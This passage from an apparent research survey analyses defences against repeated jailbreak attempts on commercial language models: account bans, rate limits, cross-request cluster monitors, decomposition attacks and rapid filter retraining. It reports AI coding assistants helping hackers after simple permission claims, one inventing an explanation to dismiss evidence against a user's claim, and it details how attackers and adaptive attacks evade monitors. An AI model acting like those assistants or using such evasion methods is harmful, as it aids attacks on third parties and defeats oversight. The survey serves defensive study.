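If f is 20% and k is 5, an account lasts about 25 failed attempts. If p is 1%, 25 attempts give a 22% chance of success. An attacker who wants 1,000 attempts needs about 40 accounts, which cost $200 in total if each costs $5 to set up. The attempts cost only $3 at the example prices above.

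More generally, if each attempt costs a and each account costs c, the average cost of a first success is about

(a + cf/k) / p.

| p | Cost without bans | Cost with bans |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.30 | $20 |
| 0.1% | $3 | $203 |
| 0.01% | $30 | $2,030 |

The formula has p in the denominator, so a defence that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed makes the attack ten times more expensive. Bans multiply that cost by nearly 70 in this example, but they do little against a strong attack. If p is 10%, the first account has a 93% chance of succeeding within its 25 attempts.

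Davies and colleagues never had to replace an account, because theirs were exempt from bans. Their search uses the difference between flagged and unflagged prompts, so suppose that the classifier flagged half of them. If each account lasted for five flags and cost $5 to replace, 660,000 queries would use up 66,000 accounts and cost $330,000, a thousand times what the team paid. The flag rate and account price are made up to illustrate how much the exemption could matter.

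The provider has to catch the attacker during the search, because using a finished jailbreak prefix takes far fewer queries than finding one. Davies and colleagues tested their prefixes on new biology questions and scored the answers for harmful detail. Against OpenAI's classifier, non-empty answers scored 76% on average, and the best of up to 50 tries at each question averaged 94%. A working prefix also stops the classifier from flagging the request, so someone who buys or borrows one can use it from a new account with little risk of a ban.

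### What providers do

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, more than twice the 690,000 it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2025). These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where the company doesn't offer its models, so they don't show how many bans were for jailbreaking. They also count accounts rather than people, and one operator can hold thousands of accounts.

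In the second half of 2025, users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. This is weak evidence that wrongful bans are rare, because there were less than 4% as many appeals as bans, and people who lose an account by mistake may open another or move to a competitor instead of appealing.

Anthropic can also require identity verification when an account shows signs of abuse, such as reselling access or operating from an unsupported country. Users who fail it lose the account. In February 2026 the company tightened checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the routes that fraudsters exploited most. In the arithmetic above, identity checks raise c, the cost of each new account.

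When Anthropic finds accounts that belong to a reselling network, it tries to trace them to one organisation and act against them together. After some bans, it also watches for attempts to open new accounts. OpenAI's stricter setting for risky accounts, described earlier, is a milder option than a ban. It lowers p rather than N for that account, and a wrongly suspected user keeps most of the service.

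Enforcement works less well when the provider can't see what an account has been doing. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and answers. In one of Anthropic's cases, a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in unsupported regions used a service with zero data retention to hide what they were asking. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

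### How many accounts one attacker can run

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue that before calling a defence effective, researchers should state how many queries an attacker can make. Money, quotas, rate limits and monitoring restrict that number, but it also depends on how well the attacker can get around them.

The best evidence on this comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned one, another replaced it. Anthropic's September report gives figures for further campaigns.

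| Company | Accounts | Requests | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million in one day | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | about 771,000 in ten days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 in 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 in ten days | about 6 |

Even Alibaba's accounts averaged only 6% of what a limit of ten requests a minute would allow. A rate limit low enough to slow them would also have blocked many ordinary programmers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba continued its campaign from a second pool.

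A joint advisory on these campaigns from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes attackers who spread traffic across several providers and resellers, using software that automatically switches routes when a provider blocks one. The agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. An attacker with thousands of accounts can avoid this pattern by using each one lightly, so a provider would have to link requests across accounts to detect the attack.

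These were large companies with money and staff, so they show what well-resourced attackers can do, not what a typical criminal can. Most distillation requests also look harmless individually, whereas failed jailbreaks raise flags, so accounts used for jailbreaking will probably be banned much sooner. If each account lasts for 25 failed attempts, as in the example above, a network of 20,000 accounts still provides 500,000 attempts, while ten accounts provide 250. Bans therefore restrict individuals and small groups far more than organisations of this size.

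### Attacks that need few live attempts

Libon and colleagues count calls to the provider's model and distinct prompts towards the attacker's budget, but not local computing. This accounting fits suffix attacks well, because an attacker can run millions of trials on a private copy of an open-weight model and send the commercial model only the few suffixes that worked best.

Developing attacks offline on other models weakens a rate limit more when the attacks transfer well to the target model. In 2023, a handful of suffixes developed this way were enough to make GPT-3.5 comply with most harmful requests. When Hoang and colleagues tried single GCG suffixes on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the suffixes almost never worked, so attackers may now need many live attempts even with suffixes made offline. Attacks on filters may transfer better, as the one by McKenzie and colleagues did.

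### The burden on legitimate users

Limits strict enough to stop a patient attacker would also stop many customers. An autonomous coding assistant may call the model hundreds of times for one task. The security group Cisco Talos examined an operation in which an assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions. The user was breaking into video services, but an assistant doing legitimate programming can carry out just as many. At a limit of ten requests a minute, 4,200 actions would take seven hours if each needed one call to the model.

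Banning accounts after a set number of flags can also shut out honest customers who send many requests. The final classifier design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If all of those refusals were mistakes and five flags closed an account, an honest customer would be banned after about 10,000 requests. A large business could send that many in a day, and a biologist would probably collect flags faster than most customers.

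A provider could instead act on the share of an account's requests that it flags. This is fairer to heavy users, but attackers can hide failed attempts among harmless requests. If the provider flags 20% of attempts and acts when more than 1% of an account's requests are flagged, an attacker needs at least 19 harmless requests for each attempt. With a limit of ten requests a minute, this reduces the attacker's attempts from 14,400 a day to 720. The share-based rule and the rate limit therefore work better together than either does alone. The network of 20,000 accounts that Anthropic saw similarly mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

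Another approach is to give verified users more freedom. After reviewing five cases of possible biological misuse, Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. Stolen keys are a problem here too, because a thief who uses a trusted customer's key may also get that customer's looser limits.

### What real attackers do

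Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, examines prompt logs and other files from hackers' computers and servers. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave these files behind, and according to Axios, the hackers exposed them online by mistake.

Talos found that, most of the time, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no elaborate encoding or technical tricks. Many users said that they owned the target. Others described the work as a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws, or as a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into practice systems. One bulk emailer's assistant objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the user claimed that the recipients were old customers, the assistant withdrew its objection and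 invented an explanation for the evidence against the claim.

One fraudster saved a note in the model's long-term memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so the claim carried over to every new session. The builders of Hephaestus, a toolkit for automated break-ins, divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents so that none had the whole plan, and described the tasks in neutral words. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted.

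Models refused in other cases, sometimes too late. One model objected to a user's tool for flooding websites with traffic only after writing a working version. Another user spent a long time trying to persuade a model to attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to a model without safety training, which complied.

For requests like these, the chance that a single attempt would succeed was apparently high enough that limiting attempts would have made little difference. The requests were also unusually hard to judge because security professionals ask for much the same things, which Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios puts models "in a tough spot". A request for help with a biological weapon has fewer innocent explanations, so claiming to have permission should work less often.

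Talos presents case studies instead of success rates, so its findings can't be used to estimate p. The sample also leaves out attackers careful enough not to expose their files, and it over-represents coding tools that store prompts locally. Someone sending thousands of suffixes from a script might leave no such log, and for some hackers Talos recovered settings and finished tools but no conversations. The logs are therefore weak evidence that bulk attacks are rare. Talos often could not tell whether a user who claimed to be doing authorised testing was lying, but the logs are good evidence that simple claims work.

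Anthropic, which can observe attacks as a provider, also found people who switched models instead of trying again. The developers of the life-science platform set it up to use a more permissive competitor for requests that Claude would refuse. A researcher working on bird flu used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weaker models, because classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones. Stricter limits at one company may therefore move such users elsewhere. This still reduces harm if the models they move to are less capable, as Anthropic believes happened with the bird flu researcher.

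At least one real attacker has tried thousands of techniques to find ones that work. An AI company that wanted Claude's hidden reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep from competitors, sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, but a few worked, and the company then used those techniques in a larger campaign. Under a rate limit of ten requests a minute, a single account could have sent all the requests in about 20 hours.

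## Monitoring across requests and repairing defences

An attacker who makes a thousand attempts at one harmful request sends the provider a thousand related prompts. Stateful monitoring evaluates each prompt together with earlier ones, so every attempt adds evidence that a filter checking each prompt alone can't use. Providers can also retrain their filters on the attacks they observe, but retraining takes hours or days, and many attacks take minutes.

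### Why a group gives an attack away

Suppose a filter flags 5% of an attacker's prompts and 1% of harmless ones. A single flag is weak evidence of an attack because harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. If the provider can gather 200 related prompts, it can detect attackers more reliably with the same filter by reviewing any group with at least six flags. If the flags are independent, an attacker's group reaches six flags 94% of the time and a harmless group 1.6% of the time.

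Monitoring across requests only works if the provider can tell which prompts come from the same attack. Grouping prompts by account fails against someone with thousands of accounts, so the provider also has to compare their contents. This is fairly easy for most bulk attacks because the prompts are so similar. A suffix attack repeats the same harmful request in plain words and changes only the end, and a search program usually makes only small changes to its previous prompt.

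### From images to text

Researchers first developed stateful monitoring for image classifiers. The attacker tries to make the classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Without the model's weights, the attacker has to send one altered picture after another. Each resembles the last because each step is small and because an attacker who sees only the label must test many nearby pictures to learn which changes help.

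Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, stored a compressed version of every picture an account had sent. For each new picture, their system calculated the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier ones and reported an attack if the distance was too small. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. Both attacks they tested always succeeded eventually, but one triggered 6,377 detections over about 325,000 queries and the other 288 over about 14,700. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, almost the fastest possible rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures. If each detection cost the attacker a $5 account, one mislabelled picture would cost about $31,900 with the first attack and $1,440 with the second.

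An attacker with enough money could still pay. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each picture with those from all users and rejects every suspicious match. It gives each picture a short fingerprint made with one-way hashes, calculations that nobody can practically reverse. It detected most attacks within two to six queries, and no attack succeeded. Persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the design by Chen and colleagues, which cleared its history after each detection.

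Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) note in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that an adaptive attack published in 2023 broke both defences. Image researchers have since looked for evidence other than similarity. For example, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) adds a check for patterns over time in the classifier's results.

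Text is harder to monitor than images. The final picture in an image attack has to stay close to the original, so some of the queries resemble each other. A text attacker can completely reword a request without changing what it asks for, so a monitor has to compare meanings, which are harder to measure than differences between pixels. Ordinary users also often send similar requests, though they rarely send nearly identical pictures. For example, hundreds of students may ask about the same chemical reaction the night before an exam. A text monitor therefore has to identify which groups of similar requests are harmful, as well as which requests are similar.

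*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an early text monitor that kept a separate history for each user. The paper was mainly concerned with decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into questions that look harmless separately. If a monitor reads only a user's latest prompts, harmless ones soon push the harmful ones out of view. This monitor instead kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one rose from 71% for single prompts to 86% for whole users. Mixing in many harmless prompts still caused many more false alarms, and the method assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to that person.

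### A monitor that groups requests as they arrive

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped that assumption. They cite a case in which attackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations by splitting the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic uncovered the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. The new monitor tries to do this automatically, while the requests are still arriving:

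1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that reads one conversation at a time, gives the new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the conversation into a list of numbers, e. Conversations with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system compares e with the average list, c, of each existing cluster and finds the cluster for which the product ⟨e, c⟩ is highest. If that value is above a threshold, the request joins the cluster and shifts its average slightly. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
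4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries and discards duplicates. If the new request has a high score, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set total, a second language model reads the request and those entries together.
5. The second model allows or refuses the request. Its instructions give more weight to a pattern across several sessions than to repetition within one.

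Clustering reduces the computation needed for each new request. If a million past conversations form 10,000 clusters, the system makes 10,000 comparisons per request instead of a million. The second model processes so few requests that about 99% of traffic passes almost as quickly as it would with the standard monitor alone.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on cybersecurity tasks that one AI agent had divided among several others, each of which saw only an innocent-looking part. They hid these attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request.

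| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times as much | With clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 times as much | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times as much | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times as much | Standard, stricter | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times as much | With clusters, stricter | 85.0% | 4.30% |

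The clusters help at both levels of traffic, but the false positive rates are high for a commercial service. One simulated stream mixed 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 harmless ones. Refusing 1.47% of the harmless ones means about 400 wrong refusals, more than the number of harmful conversations. Attacks are probably much rarer than one in 100 in real traffic, so wrong refusals would outnumber them by far more. For comparison, the final design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of production traffic.

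Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and clusters, and they made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. They found that the monitor sometimes split one attack across neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous requests caused false alarms when they stayed in its memory too long. The final version therefore examines several related clusters at once and ranks their contents by how suspicious they are.

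The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks among the testers' attacks, although it was not designed to. People developing a jailbreak reused variants of it under different user names, and the monitor flagged these variants more often as they accumulated across sessions. A longer history within one conversation improved detection only up to a point.

### A test against repeated jailbreak attempts

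In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues published the first study of how well this kind of monitor stops automated jailbreak searches. They built their own version of the design by Brown and colleagues and attacked it with 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacker learned only whether the system had blocked each prompt. The monitor had no account information, so it grouped prompts by content alone.

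| Attack | Maximum attempts per request | Success against a single-prompt filter | Success with clusters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |

The monitor also stopped a Best-of-N attack. Once a cluster contained five prompts, a second model reviewed a sample of them. If it classified the cluster as harmful, the system blocked every later prompt that fell into it. From then on, the attacker received only refusals and could not tell which changes were helping.

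If a monitor closes a cluster after five attempts, an attacker whose prompts all fall in that cluster has an effective N of five. When p is 1%, this cuts the attacker's chance of success from near certainty with 1,000 attempts to 4.9%. When p is 20%, the attacker still has a 67% chance of success within five attempts. Like a cap on attempts, the monitor therefore works best when p is already small. This may also be why PAIR kept some of its success, since it can find a jailbreak within a few rewrites, while Boundary Point Jailbreaking needs a long search.

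These reductions are large, but the test was easier for the monitor than real traffic would be, because the runs that measured attack success included no harmless prompts to dilute the attacker's clusters. With only 35 requests, 0% is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%. On the other hand, Sabolić and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the filter let the harmful request through, without checking whether a model would have answered it. A real system would also have the model's refusal training and a filter on its answers.

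Attackers who adapted to the monitor reached success rates of up to 100%. Sabolić and colleagues tested general-purpose models given written instructions rather than classifiers trained for the task, and they did not attack any company's deployed system. Even so, their results resemble those for the image defences, which stopped existing attacks and then failed against new ones. A provider can expect a cluster monitor to stop today's standard search programs, but not an attacker who knows how it works and has time to prepare.

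### False alarms and stored conversations

A system that blocks a whole cluster also blocks the harmless requests in it. In the test by Sabolić and colleagues, adding clusters raised the share of harmless prompts blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. On a service with a million harmless prompts a day, that would mean 35,000 wrong refusals instead of 3,500. People who work on sensitive subjects would be wrongly refused more often than others, because their requests would keep falling into the same blocked cluster.

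Some harmless requests are refused because the defence keeps a harmful cluster blocked. In the original design by Brown and colleagues, the second model judges each suspicious request separately, so a harmless one can still get through. A provider could also send prompts from a blocked cluster to a slower, more careful check, which would take more computing time but only for a few percent of traffic.

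Monitoring across requests also requires the provider to store the requests. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that storing users' queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, which was one reason they kept compressed versions. Blacklight needed only fingerprints and could delete its history every day or two. A text monitor can't protect privacy as easily, because its second model has to read the stored conversations. It may also read a harmless user's conversation alongside those of strangers. For business customers with zero data retention, the provider may have no history to search.

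Deleting the history sooner protects users but helps patient attackers. Suppose a monitor reviews a cluster of similar prompts once it has five members, and deletes its history after two days. An attacker could send four similar prompts every two days without triggering a review, but at that rate 1,000 attempts would take 500 days. Even a short history therefore seriously hinders bulk attacks, as long as the monitor detects that the prompts are similar.

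### When accounts cannot be linked

Decomposition attacks are harder to stop than repeated jailbreaks because none of the requests is forbidden. Suppose a harmful program needs three pieces of code that honest programmers also ask for, and three accounts request one piece each. The accounts may belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who assembles the program on a private computer. The provider receives the same requests either way, so analysing them cannot distinguish the two cases.

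Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, calculated the best result that an ideal monitor could achieve in this situation. To stop a task, the monitor has to withhold at least one piece, and it does least damage by choosing the piece that the fewest honest users want. Let D be the number of honest requests for those pieces, added up over all the harmful tasks, and let B be the number of honest requests that the monitor refuses on average. If the attacker tries each piece once, and nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from honest ones, the lowest possible success rate on the worst-protected task is

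max(0, 1 − B/D).

Sun and colleagues built a test with 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. D was 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean refusing 17.5% of the harmless requests. If the provider refused only 1% of them, or about 114, the attackers' success rate under the formula would be 94%.

Real monitors did no better. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including a version of the cluster monitor, and allowed each to refuse at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that were new to the monitors, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt per piece and every time with two.

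A monitor can do much better if honest requests come from established accounts and the attacker's come from new ones. An ideal monitor could then stop every single-attempt attack while refusing about 0.8% of harmless requests. But this advantage is easily lost. A simple text classifier let through 8.75% of attacks in a favourable version of the test, but 98.75% when attackers could retry each piece once.

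This limit applies much less to suffix attacks and other repeated jailbreaks. Each attempt contains or disguises a request that is itself forbidden, so a monitor can flag the group as harmful without account information, as the one that Sabolić and colleagues tested did. For decomposition attacks, Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable links between accounts, or measures that make new identities expensive. Providers can also restrict what users can do with the answers, for example by limiting access to tools.

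### Retraining a filter from a few examples

A monitor can block an attack in progress, but the filter still has the weakness that the attack exploited. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes repairing the filter as soon as the provider has observed a few successful jailbreaks. Developers adversarially train a model before they know which attacks people will use, whereas rapid response starts from attacks that have already worked.

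A handful of examples is too few to train on, so Peng and colleagues generated more, a step they call proliferation. A language model reads an observed jailbreak, describes its strategy and writes new prompts that apply the strategy to other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 such prompts for each of six kinds of jailbreak, mixed them with harmless prompts and retrained a filter, Llama-Guard-2-8B, on the mixture. They then adjusted the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same as before.

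They tested the filter in front of three models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o. After the filter had learned from one example of each kind of jailbreak, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants that the filter had not seen, such as a different cipher or a story in place of a coding task, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Another method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules to catch the attacks, also did well on the familiar kinds but much worse on the unseen variants.

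Much of the gain came from proliferation. When Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on the observed examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across familiar and unseen variants, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 generated attempts per kind. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before, but the prompts used to test this came from the same collection as its harmless training data, so it might refuse more in other traffic.

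An attacker may offset a 15-fold reduction by trying about 15 times as many prompts. Peng and colleagues did not test attackers who redesign their methods around the retrained filter, and they name this as a question for further research.

Rapid response should work well against suffix generators, although Peng and colleagues did not test it on them. A generator's suffixes share a recognisable style, and a bulk attack gives the provider hundreds of examples. If the generator is public, as AmpleGCG-Plus is, the provider could also produce as many more as it needs. The repaired filter would still be vulnerable to a generator that produces suffixes in a different style.

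Later work confirms that filters can learn from new attacks, but they learn from some better than others. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) repeatedly updated a filter as new jailbreaks appeared and found that it lost little performance on familiar prompts. The filter was slower to learn to catch requests written in Zulu or in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, and its detection rate for these often stopped improving at a lower level.

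*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a working product. It describes a group of AI agents that has handled most updates to the security company Sangfor's filter since April 2026. Staff confirm that a new threat is real and supply at least 30 examples. The agents then write about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless. For a new style of jailbreak, they write harmless requests in the same style so that the filter doesn't learn to block the style itself. They also choose training examples based on the kinds of mistake the current filter makes.

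This system adapts the filter to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours, which in practice meant a few days to two weeks per threat. Over two months, the agents handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The sixth update still started from a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, so retraining takes little compute. A company with a larger filter and stricter release tests might need longer.

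### How quickly a repair must arrive

Let T be the time from an attacker's first attempt until the repaired filter is running. The repair comes before the attack succeeds only if the attack needs more attempts than the attacker's accounts can make in time T. The table assumes ten requests a minute per account.

| Response | Time taken | Attempts from one account | Attempts from 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
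| Cluster monitor closes a group of five | Almost none | 5 | 5, if they all join one cluster |
| Automated retraining | 16 to 24 hours | 9,600 to 14,400 | about 1 million to 1.4 million |
| Manual retraining | 3 to 14 days | about 43,000 to 200,000 | about 4 million to 20 million |

Retraining is too slow to stop someone who sends 100 suffixes from one account in ten minutes, so only a defence that acts during the attack can stop them. Retraining within a day could interrupt a long search, such as the 660,000 queries that the UK AI Security Institute used against Anthropic's classifier, but only if the attacker had fewer than about 46 accounts. The provider also has to notice the attack first, and the time this takes adds to T.

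Finding jailbreaks faster may therefore matter as much as speeding up the training. Peng and colleagues suggest paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, which works if well-meaning people find the same weaknesses before criminals do. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that collects examples automatically. When its check on the prompt misses a jailbreak but its check on the answer catches it, the system saves the prompt for the next update of the prompt filter. It does not save jailbreaks that get past both checks.

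A repair that comes too late to stop the first harmful answer can still stop later ones. Such repairs help most against universal jailbreaks and projects that need many answers over several weeks. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone when a single answer could do serious damage, which is where repairs help least.

The best time to collect examples of attack prompts is while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak prefix, because the filter rarely flags prompts that use the finished one. A provider could group the prompts flagged during the search and retrain the filter on them before anyone uses the finished prefix. Nobody has yet tested whether a filter trained on the failed prompts would also block the one that works.
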